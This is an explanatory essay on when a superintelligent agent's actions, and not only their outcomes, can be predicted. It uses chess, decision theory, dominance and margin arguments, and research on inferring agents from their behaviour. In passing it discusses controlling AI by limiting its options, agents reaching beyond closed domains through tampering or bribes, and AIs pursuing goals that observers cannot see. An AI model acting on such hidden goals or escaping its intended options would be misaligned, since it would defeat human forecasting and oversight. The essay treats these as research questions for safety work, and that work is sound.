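# When few options make a superintelligent agent's behavior predictable

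## Predicting the actions and the results of a more capable agent

A superintelligent agent is far better than any human at predicting, planning and finding means to its goals. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, have long asked how much people could know in advance about such an agent's behavior. The usual answer is that people could not foresee its particular actions but could often foresee the results. Sometimes they could foresee the action too, since an agent with very few options, one of them plainly the best for its goal, may be easy to predict however capable it is. Specifying exactly when this holds is harder than it seems, but it matters to anyone who hopes to forecast an advanced AI's behavior or control it by limiting what it can do.

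### Agents and expected utility

The standard model of an agent starts from a goal, some beliefs and a set of options. The goal is a ranking of outcomes. Where the strength of preference matters, a utility function expresses the ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The beliefs are probabilities: how likely each outcome is if the agent takes a given option. The option set is everything the agent can in fact do in the situation. For each option *a* the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by its probability and adds up the products:

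EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

This sum is the option's expected utility, and the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls choosing by expected consequences "consequentialism".

Suppose a chess player values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0, and is choosing between a sacrifice and a quiet move. The player thinks the sacrifice wins 50% of the time, draws 30% and loses 20%, so the sacrifice has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. The quiet move wins 20% of the time and otherwise draws, for an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, so the player sacrifices. A stronger player in the same position looks a few moves further and finds a good defense to the sacrifice. This player thinks the sacrifice wins 30% of the time, draws 20% and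 loses 50%, for an expected utility of 0.40, and plays the quiet move. The two players had the same goal and the same two options but differed in capability, which covers how much an agent knows, how well it works out consequences and how many of its options it finds. Because capability can change the choice, knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do.

The model is an idealization. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that traditional models of this kind treat the agent as separate from its environment and able to model that environment in every detail. Such an agent would have no trouble predicting a chess champion, because the rules of chess determine everything that can follow from a position. People who know the rules still cannot work out everything that follows from them. They lack logical omniscience, the knowledge of every consequence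 of what one already knows, and in chess this is the only reason a better player is hard to predict.

### Vinge's principle

The best-known statement of the difficulty of predicting a smarter agent came out of science fiction. The writer Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later stated the lesson as a law that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who knew what such a character would think would have to be that smart.

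Vinge's principle applies the lesson to real agents, and the standard example is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. It lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 in 1997, the first match victory of a machine over a reigning champion, according to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026). A forecaster, meaning the less capable person trying to predict the agent, who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. No amateur plays that well, so no amateur has that knowledge. Deep Blue's programmers didn't have it either, because in building a machine that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to intuit its moves.

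*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof works if "smarter" means "makes better decisions", and then it is close to a restatement of the definition. It does not rule out predicting some of the agent's decisions, because a forecaster who gets some right and misses others is not thereby as smart as the agent. For example, a chess beginner can predict a grandmaster's move with certainty when the grandmaster is in check and has only one legal reply.

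The argument is also compatible with forecasts that are merely better than chance, as Yampolskiy grants. Regan (2024), a computer scientist, models chess decisions by giving each legal move a probability that depends on how highly a strong chess program rates it. Such a model can provide useful information about what players will do without identifying the exact move each time. But it relies on a strong program's ratings, so it doesn't show that a weak forecaster can predict a strong agent unaided.

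That last point is behind an objection from a reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*. Deep Blue is a program, so a person with enough paper could carry out its computations by hand and get every move right. The reader asks whether the machine is then smarter at all, or only faster. The entry's claim is only that the programmers give up the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid", which covers this case. Still, the reader has a point, because anyone with an exact copy of a program and its exact inputs can run the copy and read off the answer, unless the program also draws on chance. But they would be letting the agent make its choice early rather than working out the choice from its goal and situation, and if the real inputs differ from the ones they tried, they still can't predict what it will choose.

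### Knowing the result without the moves

An action prediction forecasts the specific thing an agent will do, while an outcome prediction forecasts the result it will bring about, but not how. One can be much easier to make than the other. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program. A human player can't predict Stockfish's next move but can predict, with almost no doubt, who will win.

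Stockfish's developers describe Stockfish 18 as stronger than any human, even on old hardware. In their tests, it gained up to 46 points over Stockfish 17 on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over Stockfish 18, and won more than three times as many pairs of games against it as it lost. To do that, it had to make some different moves. So a person who had memorized how Stockfish 17 plays would be wrong about some of its successors' moves, but would be just as certain to lose to them.

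Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", if one is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. To guess either man's next move, Yudkowsky would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the final position, in which he assigns most of the probability to positions that Kasparov has won.

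The same essay gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor has never seen. The visitor can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at each intersection, but was confident enough of the destination to get in. That confidence depends on the friend wanting the visitor to make the flight, planning well enough to get there, and knowing the city. The first condition is about the goal and the other two are about capability, and the forecast fails if any of them is false. Getting the goal wrong is the worst mistake, because if the friend secretly wants the visitor to miss the flight, good planning and knowledge of the streets make that result more likely. The predicted result must also be achievable, since no chess player, however strong, can win with only a king left.

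A chess player's goal is known from the start, but a superintelligent agent's goal may be the hardest thing to find out, and how much we can predict depends on how much we know about it. Yampolskiy collects some hopeful answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the values of a superintelligence's creators, or of whoever governs afterwards, would largely determine the future of the world, so if only a few sets of values are plausible, only a few futures are. This predicts outcomes rather than individual actions, and it is only as reliable as the guess about values. The physicist Michael Nielsen more modestly proposed ruling out futures that the laws of physics do not allow. Some of an agent's actions may also be predictable without knowing its final goal, because a few things, such as a supply of energy, are useful for almost any goal.

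Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that predicting results without predicting actions is special to intelligence. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path around the bumpers, but everybody knows it ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. The room's temperature is predictable for as long as the thermostat works, even though the heating switches on at times that depend on unforeseeable weather. This reader saw nothing strange in that, since all control systems behave that way.

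The thermostat is a partly fair comparison because, like the driver, it adjusts its actions to reach a set result. But a forecaster who cannot predict a thermostat lacks only facts, and could easily work out when it will switch given the weather and the number of people in the room. In chess, both players see the whole board, and the weaker one still cannot predict the stronger one's next move. Another commenter noticed a different problem with the pinball comparison. A forecaster can work out where the ball will finish from the probabilities of it bouncing left or right each time, but cannot work out who will win a chess game from their own probabilities for each of a strong player's moves.

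### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this last claim precise. A forecaster plays against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal move. The forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which move Deep Blue will choose. If there are 20 legal moves and the forecaster gives each of them 5%, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because moves rated at 5% are played 5% of the time. The forecaster then plays a second opponent, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that the forecaster would write down for Deep Blue in that position.

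The forecaster has exactly the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but expects to lose the game to Deep Blue and has a fair chance of beating RandomBlue.

Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose that at every turn the forecaster puts 5% of the probability on moves that lose the game, and recognizes them as blunders only after they are played. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue avoids all of them with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Deep Blue, if it is nearly as good as its record suggests, avoids them almost every time because it works out where the moves lead, which RandomBlue does not do. The two opponents differ only because the forecaster cannot work this out either. A forecaster who could would assign the blunders no probability for Deep Blue, and RandomBlue, drawing its moves from the corrected probabilities, would stop making them.

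A surprising move also has opposite implications for the forecaster depending on which opponent plays it. Suppose the forecaster thinks move *x* would give the opponent a 60% chance of winning and move *z* only 30%, and the opponent plays *z*. If the opponent is RandomBlue, it has randomly selected a poor move, so the forecaster has no reason to revise the 30% and can be pleased. Deep Blue plays *z* only if its search gave *z* a higher expected value than every other move. In that case, *z* is probably much better than the forecaster thought, perhaps better than the 60% that *x* seemed to offer. The forecaster may instead have overrated *x*, but that is less likely because *z* also came out ahead of all the remaining moves. The forecaster should now expect to lose sooner. *If Anyone Builds It* notes in a footnote that a surprising move from a smarter player implies a fact about the possibilities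 of chess that the weaker player did not know before.

This reasoning requires good evidence that the opponent is strong, because a faulty program or a player with a goal other than winning also makes odd moves. Deep Blue's win over the world champion provided that evidence. If an agent had a weaker record, a forecaster would be unsure whether the same odd move was strong or weak.

Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for this state of mind, in which one is less sure of the agent's exact actions and more sure of the outcome. An AI designing a more capable successor would also be in this state. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announces a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that such a designer must reason about its successor abstractly, since a designer able to predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart.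 They add that the usual framework of expected utility maximization fails to reflect this. The formula for expected utility accounts for uncertainty about the world but not for uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

### An exception for simple and closed domains

Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty briefly notes that unpredictability "may break down if the domain is extremely simple and sufficiently closed", because the forecaster may then already know the best possible play. A superintelligent agent cannot improve on that play, so it cannot surprise the forecaster. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge’s principle?* includes the same limit in the principle itself, applying it only to "rich" domains, which are too complicated for the forecaster to make perfect decisions in. This excludes games like tic-tac-toe.

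Being simple and being closed are separate conditions. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it will not reach out and knock the board over. Chess against such a program is closed but far from simple. A person deciding whether to press one of two buttons seems to be in the opposite case, because the choice is simple but the person could also do something other than press a button.

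Neither source gives a test for how simple or closed a domain has to be. Requiring perfect play in a small game is also stricter than necessary, because the grandmaster with one legal reply is predictable even though nobody has solved the game. If a forecaster knows what an agent wants and can list what it can do, when will every agent above some level of capability make the same choice?

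## When goals and options fix a choice

An agent's choice is fixed if the same option has the highest expected utility under every set of beliefs that an agent above some level of capability might hold. A forecaster who knows this can predict the action without knowing which of those beliefs the agent has.

In symbols, let *A* be the option set and let *B* be the collection of all the probability assignments P that agents above the threshold might use. For a given goal, option *a* is a fixed choice if

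EU(*a*) > EU(*b*)

for every other option *b* in *A* and every P in *B*. The level of the threshold matters. A low threshold lets in more agents with more varied beliefs, and a single exception among them breaks the condition. A high threshold makes the condition easier to meet, but then the forecaster has to know that the agent really is that capable.

The agents in the collection share a goal and an option set, so they differ only in what they know and how well they work out consequences. The question is whether those differences ever change which option comes out on top. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, study the same question from the agent's side. One of their examples has two possible states of the world and, apart from an option that pays nothing, these choices:

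| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on state 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sure payoff | 2 | 2 |
| Gamble on state 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

The sure payoff is best for any agent whose probability for state 2 is between 1/3 and 4/5. An agent that learns something that moves its probability from 1/2 to 3/4 therefore still takes the sure payoff. De Lara and Gossner prove that information is valuable to an agent only if it might make a previously optimal option suboptimal. So if a choice is fixed, a more capable agent's extra information has no value to it in that decision.

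*Revelation Control* (2026) similarly argues that information can help predict what will happen and still have no value for choosing from a finite menu of actions. But the paper adds that a small part of a very complicated situation may be enough to change the best action. A forecaster can therefore conclude little from how much an agent knows, since one fact can matter more than many others.

### Two buttons and dominance

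Suppose an agent's only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It can press one button that makes 1 paperclip or another that makes 2, and nothing else it can do affects the number of paperclips. Every agent with this goal that understands the buttons presses the second. The capability threshold here is very low, and capability above it doesn't change the choice because there is no better option. Vinge's principle doesn't prevent a forecaster from predicting this choice, since the forecaster already knows the best option.

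The prediction can hold even when the consequences are uncertain. Suppose the machine behind the buttons might contain good wire or bad wire. With good wire, the first button makes 3 paperclips and the second makes 4. With bad wire, they make 1 and 2. The second button dominates the first, meaning that it makes more paperclips in either case. An agent will therefore press the second button whether it is sure the wire is good, sure the wire is bad, or has no idea.

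To see why this works in general, write *s* for a possible state of the facts and U(*a*, *s*) for the utility of taking option *a* in that state. If the probability of each state is the same whichever option the agent takes, then

EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = Σ P(*s*) × [U(*a*, *s*) − U(*b*, *s*)]

When *a* dominates *b*, every difference in the square brackets is positive. Probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, so the sum is positive too. This holds for any probabilities, so an option that dominates all the others is a fixed choice, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the probabilities.

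The formula uses one probability for each state, which is valid only if the agent's choice does not affect which state occurs. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls this condition act-state independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example where this condition fails. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail the exam, so they should not study. This reasoning ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely.

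With some invented numbers, let passing be worth 10 and a free evening 1. Not studying gives 11 with a pass and 1 with a fail, against 10 and 0 for studying, so it looks dominant. But if the student passes 90% of the time after studying and 40% of the time otherwise, studying has an expected utility of 9 and not studying has 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 5. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same case to explain why the states in such a table must be independent of the acts. (Whether they are independent can itself be a matter of dispute, as in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.)

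### A sure amount or two boxes

Many choices have no dominant option. Suppose the paperclip agent can either take 6 paperclips for certain or open one of two closed boxes, one holding 10 paperclips and the other empty.

An agent that cannot tell the boxes apart expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 paperclips from opening one, so it takes the 6. An agent that can infer the contents, perhaps from a slight difference in how the boxes sit, opens the full one and gets 10. An agent in between, which assigns probability *q* to a particular box being full, expects 10*q* from opening it and will do so if *q* is above 0.6. These agents have the same goal and the same three options but can choose differently, so even a forecaster who understands the offer perfectly has to consider how capable the agent is.

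Changing the sure amount shows where the dependence ends:

| Sure amount | Agent that cannot tell the boxes apart | Agent that knows the contents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Opens either box | Opens the full box |
| 6 | Takes the sure amount | Opens the full box |
| 11 | Takes the sure amount | Takes the sure amount |

If every agent that understands the offer counts as above the threshold, the choice is fixed only when the sure amount exceeds 10, the most that an agent with perfect knowledge could find in a box. The ignorant agent can only compare the sure amount with the average value of opening a box, but exceeding that average is not enough to fix the choice for every agent.

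A forecaster could try to avoid this problem by raising the threshold to include only agents able to infer the contents. With 6 paperclips on offer, all of those agents open the full box, so the choice is again fixed under the definition. But a forecaster who doesn't know which box is full can't predict which one the agents will open. The forecaster can only make an outcome prediction, that the agent will end up with 10 paperclips, and even that requires knowing that the agent can read the clues. An action prediction requires a fixed choice that the forecaster can identify.

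Predicting the agent's choice also requires more exact knowledge of its goal with the boxes than with the buttons. An agent might prefer more paperclips to fewer but value them by the square of their number. The ignorant agent would then value the sure amount at 36 and a box at 0.5 × 100 = 50, so it would gamble. If the sure amount is 11, it makes no difference how strongly the agent prefers more paperclips to fewer.

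### Ruling out options

A forecaster who cannot predict which option an agent will choose may still be able to make an exclusion forecast, a prediction that the agent will not take a certain option. In the box example with a sure amount of 4, no agent that understands the offer takes the 4.

Troffaes gives a richer example, in which a coin toss determines the payoffs of six options. The coin's probability of heads is unknown but lies between 28% and 70%.

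| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 |

Troffaes wrote the example for a decision maker who has too little information to settle on one probability. It applies equally to a forecaster who doesn't know which probability the agent uses. None of the six options dominates another. Option 2 has the highest expected payoff if the probability of heads is below 40%, option 3 if it is between 40% and about 67%, and option 1 above that. The agent might therefore choose any of these three, but it will not choose options 4, 5 or 6. If the forecaster could narrow the range to between 45% and 60%, option 3 would be the only one the agent would choose.

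Option 2 beats the sure 2.35 when heads is unlikely, option 3 beats it when heads is more likely, and at every probability at least one of them does. An agent that takes option 3 with probability 80% and option 2 with probability 20% expects 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than 2.35 whatever the agent believes about the coin. A forecaster who only compared options in pairs would fail to rule out the 2.35, because no single alternative always beats it.

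How long an exclusion lasts as agents become more capable depends on why the option was ruled out. Options 4 and 5 are not best at any probability of heads. Option 6 is best once the probability of heads exceeds 75%, so the forecaster could rule it out only because the range of probabilities considered stopped at 70%. An agent that could work out from the toss that the coin would land heads would choose option 6 and get 4.1. A forecast that a superintelligent agent won't choose an option therefore has to hold for the beliefs of an agent that knows far more than the forecaster, not just for beliefs the forecaster finds reasonable.

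### How large a lead has to be

Forecasters rarely know the exact value of each option to the agent. Suppose they make an estimate V(*a*) for every option, and each estimate is within *e* of the expected utility that the agent itself will calculate. If option *a* leads option *b* by more than 2*e* in the estimates, then

EU(*a*) ≥ V(*a*) − *e* > V(*b*) + *e* ≥ EU(*b*)

The two outer steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle one from the size of the lead. So the choice is fixed if one option leads all the others by more than 2*e*, a condition called the margin rule. The factor of 2 is needed because the forecaster may have overrated the leading option and underrated its rival at the same time. For example, with estimates of 10 and 8.5 and an error of up to 1, the agent's values could be 9 and 9.5.

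The same bound appears in research on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards which actions to take. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) considers a program that takes the action with the highest score. An error of a given size in the scores can change the program's action only when the gap between the actions' scores is at most twice that size. *Exploration via Exploitation* (2026) splits such a gap into the difference in immediate reward and the difference in what the agent expects to happen afterwards. If one action's advantage in immediate reward is large enough, the agent makes the same choice even when its model of what happens afterwards is wrong.

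When two options have different possible errors, the lead has to exceed the sum of the errors. A forecaster who cannot tell the boxes apart values each at 5, but to an agent that knows the contents, a box is worth either 0 or 10, so the estimate could be wrong by 5. The estimate for the sure amount has no error, so the sure amount must lead by more than 5. It must therefore exceed 10, which is the right answer because a box is worth at most 10. If the forecaster instead used the larger error for both options, they would require a lead of more than 10 and would not make a prediction until the sure amount exceeded 15.

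Even the better version can be too cautious, because it treats the errors as unrelated. In the coin example, option 1 is slightly better than option 6 at every probability of heads considered. Both options are worth more when heads is more likely, so option 1 ranges from 1.12 to 2.80 and option 6 from 0.93 to 2.78. These ranges overlap almost completely, and a forecaster who looked only at them could not rule out option 6. Troffaes distinguishes the two tests. Comparing ranges, known as interval dominance, rules out one of the six options, while comparing the options at each probability rules out two. A forecaster can therefore learn more from a good estimate of the difference between two options than from separate estimates of each.

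The hard part is finding *e*. It has to cover both the forecaster's mistakes and any value the agent sees in an option because of something only the agent knows. In chess, no move can be worth more than a guaranteed win, which puts an upper limit on *e*, but that limit is usually too high to be useful. Outside games, there may not be even that kind of limit.

A tie is the extreme case of a small lead. If two buttons both make 2 paperclips, the goal gives no reason to press one over the other. The definition requires the best option to be strictly better, so the choice isn't fixed, but the forecaster can still predict that the agent will make 2 paperclips. According to Arbital, exact ties are unlikely for a program such as Deep Blue, which searches deeply and gives positions finely graded values. They are more likely when there are few options and their consequences are round numbers. A near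 tie may be just as hard to predict, since a slight difference that the forecaster never measured, such as one button using a little less electricity, could decide it. De Lara and Gossner show that an agent undecided between several best options gains from even a small piece of information that separates them.

Weak dominance, where one option is never worse than another and is better in some states, presents a similar difficulty. An agent certain that those states will not occur is indifferent between the two options, so it might take either.

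### Predicting an agent from its past behavior

In all these examples the forecaster knows what each option would lead to, but people observing a real AI system may have only a record of its past behavior. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much observers can infer from such a record. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to a world model, an internal representation of what causes what, which observers cannot inspect. Observers see the agent's circumstances, its decisions and the resulting utility in one environment, and want to predict its decisions after something in that environment changes.

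The main assumption is grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision it could make there, the probabilities it gives to the consequences match the real ones. The observers then consider all the world models compatible with what they have seen. If some decision is not the best under any of these models in the changed environment, the agent is weakly predictable, and the observers can make an exclusion forecast. If they can rule out every decision but one, the agent is strongly predictable. This is a fixed choice in which *B* consists of the beliefs of all the compatible models.

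The paper's first theorem covers changes that set some variable to a known value. For each decision, the observers look at the cases in which the variable already had that value, which a grounded agent must be right about. The record does not show how the other cases would have turned out after the change. The observers calculate one decision's worst result by assuming that all of these unknown cases go badly, and another's best result by assuming that they all go well. If the first decision's worst result is better than the second's best, the agent will not take the second. The theorem proves that this test is exact, meaning that whenever no decision passes it against another, there are compatible world models that differ on which is better.

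Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and 40% of patients in the observed population have a certain blood pressure level. The AI knows exactly how well both treatments work in that population. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take another drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

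In the example, patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can observe. Two of the types have the relevant blood pressure naturally, and here treatment 1 helps both while treatment 0 helps one. The paper describes two world models that agree about every patient in the original population. They differ only over the other three types, and only over what would happen to them with their blood pressure changed. In the first model, treatment 1 would help two of these types and treatment 0 none. In the second, treatment 0 would help all three and treatment 1 none. The predicted success rates in the new population are these:

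| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20% | 80% |
| Second world model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model gives treatment 1 and an AI with the second gives treatment 0, although nobody could tell them apart by observing the original population. The AIs have the same goal and the same two options, and both are perfectly competent in the environment where people have watched them.

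The theorem leads to the same conclusion. Treatment 1 succeeds with all of the 40% of patients who have the relevant blood pressure, and treatment 0 succeeds with half of them, or 20% of all patients. The results for the other 60% are unknown, so treatment 1 might succeed with anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients and treatment 0 with anywhere from 20% to 80%. The observers' best estimates are therefore 70% and 50%, and each could be off by 30 points. Under the margin rule they need a lead of 60 points, and they have only 20. If 90% of patients had already had the relevant blood pressure, only 10% of cases would be unknown and a lead of just over 10 points would be enough.

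Observers do worse if they know that something has changed but not how. Another theorem in the paper shows that they then can't rule anything out, whatever the agent did before. They do better if they know something about the causes at work, or if they have seen the agent perform competently in several environments, since fewer world models fit all the records.

These results are about what observers can prove, and they allow for every world model that fits the record, including some very odd ones. An observer with good medical reasons to think the first model much more likely than the second could reasonably bet on treatment 1, but could not guarantee it. A superintelligent agent might know which model is true. Its choice would then depend on a medical fact, just as the choice between the boxes depended on which one was full, and observers who didn't know that fact still couldn't predict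 the treatment.

### What the forecast takes for granted

A prediction that a choice is fixed rests on five premises. One is that the forecaster's list of options is complete. The condition compares the leading option with everything else the agent can do, so it matters whether the domain is closed.

The forecaster also has to know what the options are worth to the agent, to within the margin between them. Even small errors about its beliefs matter. When Bellot and colleagues let the medical AI's probabilities differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the worst case for treatment 1 fell from 0.4 behind treatment 0 to 0.55 behind.

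Predicting the agent's choice also requires knowing its goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says it is still an open problem to define an AI system's goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares AI systems with animals. People can usually guess that a dog wants food, so they can infer where it believes the food is from how it behaves. With a language model, they are often unsure of both the goal and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behavior. In the medical example, if the AI is pursuing a different measure of health that it developed in training, and nothing connects that measure with the one the observers recorded, they can no longer predict what it will choose.

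The fourth premise is that the forecaster knows the agent's decision theory, the rule the agent uses to choose based on its beliefs and goal. Expected utility is the standard rule, but different versions of it can lead to different choices when the agent's choice is evidence about facts it does not cause.

Finally, the agent must be competent enough to choose the best option for its goal. Arbital describes an efficient agent as one that never makes a mistake a human could predict. This is less than perfection, but it is enough when the best option is obvious to people. A less reliable agent might settle for any option whose expected utility is within some amount λ of the best. The forecaster can allow for this by requiring a lead of more than 2*e* + λ.

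## Why few options do not make an agent predictable

A short list of options helps a forecaster only if they can work out where each option leads. Suppose a superintelligent agent is asked whether White can force a win from the starting position of chess. It can say only "yes" or "no", and it wants only to answer correctly. Nobody has proved either answer. Every sufficiently capable agent with this goal will give the same answer, but the forecaster doesn't know which one and can predict only that it will be right.

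The forecaster may have a good guess. Most strong players expect perfect chess to end in a draw, and grandmasters had conjectured the same about checkers for decades before *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved it by computer. But such guesses come from knowing the game, not from having only two answers to choose from. A forecaster with no opinion about which of two answers is right will be wrong half the time.

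### Many small choices in a row

An agent that makes *n* yes-or-no choices in a row can produce any of 2ⁿ sequences. Ten choices give 1,024 sequences, and forty give more than a trillion. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* applies the same calculation to objects with forty yes-or-no attributes, then counts the possible rules for sorting those objects into two groups. There are more than two to the power of a trillion such rules. An agent that reads forty binary digits and then answers yes or no follows one of these rules, so it has that many possible ways to behave even though it has only two options.

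Having many options doesn't by itself make an agent hard to predict. If the paperclip agent gets forty turns at the machine with two buttons, it has over a trillion sequences to choose from, but it will press the better button every time. The forecaster can treat each turn separately because no press affects what later presses are worth. In chess, the value of a move depends on what can follow it, so the forecaster has to consider whole sequences.

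### Tic-tac-toe, checkers and chess

Checkers is harder to predict than tic-tac-toe, even though players have fewer legal moves per turn, about three on average compared with about four. A game of checkers lasts around 70 turns instead of at most nine, and checkers has about 10¹⁷ times as many positions.

| Game | Average legal moves per turn | Possible positions | Size of game tree | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
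| Tic-tac-toe | 4 | 5,478 | 255,168 games | Yes, in every position |
| Checkers | 2.8 | 5 × 10²⁰ | About 10⁴⁰ | Yes, from the starting position |
| Chess | 31 to 35 | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | About 10¹²⁰ | No |

The game tree contains every way a game can go. The figure for chess is a rough estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon, who assumed about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 40 pairs in a game, or 1,000⁴⁰ in total. The number of positions is Tromp's estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴*, based on a random sample of 2 million positions. Tromp and several helpers worked out whether a real game could reach each one.

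*Why a reachable position can have at most 218 playable moves* states the limit on a chess player's options in its title. Anyone who knows the rules could write down 218 moves in a few minutes, but knowing which of them is best is hard.

Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish three levels of solving a game. In an ultra-weakly solved game, people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. On large Hex boards, for example, the first player can always win, but nobody knows the winning strategy. In a weakly solved game, people also know a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. In a strongly solved game, people know the result from every position that can arise.

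Checkers is weakly solved. In a project that began in 1989, computers worked backwards from finished games to build a table of results for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Other programs then searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions in the table. The forward search took about 10¹⁴ steps, far fewer than the number of positions in the game, because a proof that one side cannot lose needs to cover only one adequate move for that side in each position, along with every possible reply.

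A program with this proof will never lose a game of checkers, even to a superintelligent agent. That is the most reliable kind of outcome prediction, but we can't use it to predict which moves the agent will make.

Some of those moves are easy to predict for a different reason. A checkers player who can capture must do so, which sometimes leaves only one legal move. In the standard numbering of the squares, if Black opens by moving from 9 to 13 and White replies from 22 to 17, Black has to capture by jumping from 13 to 22. A beginner can predict that capture, but the search programs had to examine 736,984 positions, each with a large search, to prove that the position after it is a draw.

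Even a strongly solved game can leave an action unpredictable. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw with perfect play, so a perfect player facing another has no reason to prefer any of them. But if the first player takes a corner, the second has to take the center, because each of the other seven replies loses against good play. A forecaster can predict this reply from any agent that knows the game and doesn't want to lose.

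Chess is strongly solved for positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ of these, and players can look up the result of each in an endgame table. In February 2026, the chess website Lichess announced tables for eight-piece positions in which a white and a black pawn stand on the same file and block each other's way to promotion. According to Lichess' *Op1*, these make up only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in practice. Full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

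The new tables include a position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Black could save the game only by moving the bishop to the corner square h1, but nobody established this convincingly for about thirty years. A superintelligent agent playing Black would presumably have found the move. A spectator in 1984 could have listed Black's legal moves without knowing which one the agent would choose. Today anyone can look it up, though Black's goal and options are the same.

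Tables help most when a game contains many such positions. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) describes a six-piece ending in which White has to find 262 accurate moves to win, and in most cases any mistake leads to an immediate draw. A forecaster with a 99% chance of being right about each move would get all 262 right only about 7% of the time. With the table, the forecaster could predict most of the moves with certainty.

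### What makes a domain rich

A rich domain meets two conditions. First, it has too many possibilities, arranged too irregularly, for the forecaster to search for all the best strategies. Second, the forecaster's knowledge of how the domain works does not let them easily rule out particular events or show that some goal is out of reach.

Both conditions depend on the forecaster. Tic-tac-toe may be too large for a small child to search, and checkers was too large for anyone until 2007. A domain can also meet one condition without fully meeting the other. The number of possible chemical reactions is enormous, but chemistry still rules out some outcomes. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example of making gold from lead, which no agent should manage using only non-radioactive chemicals, however smart it is.

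One ordering of domains from least to most rich starts with tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as pure logic, followed by tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the Internet and the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks as richer than Go, even though Go has around 250 legal moves per turn. Go as pure logic contains only the board and the rules, while a real game of tic-tac-toe also has an opponent, a room and perhaps a computer, any of which an agent might be able to affect.

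Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues for the claim in its title on the grounds that most real things are entangled with many others, so even a game of chess can involve bribes and tampering. According to the entry, not every connection is useful. A pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational influence on the Moon, but an agent presumably cannot isolate any effect that it could control. A forecaster can therefore rule out an event that the agent has some influence on by showing that the agent could not use that influence to bring the event about, but this is very hard to show for most physical systems.

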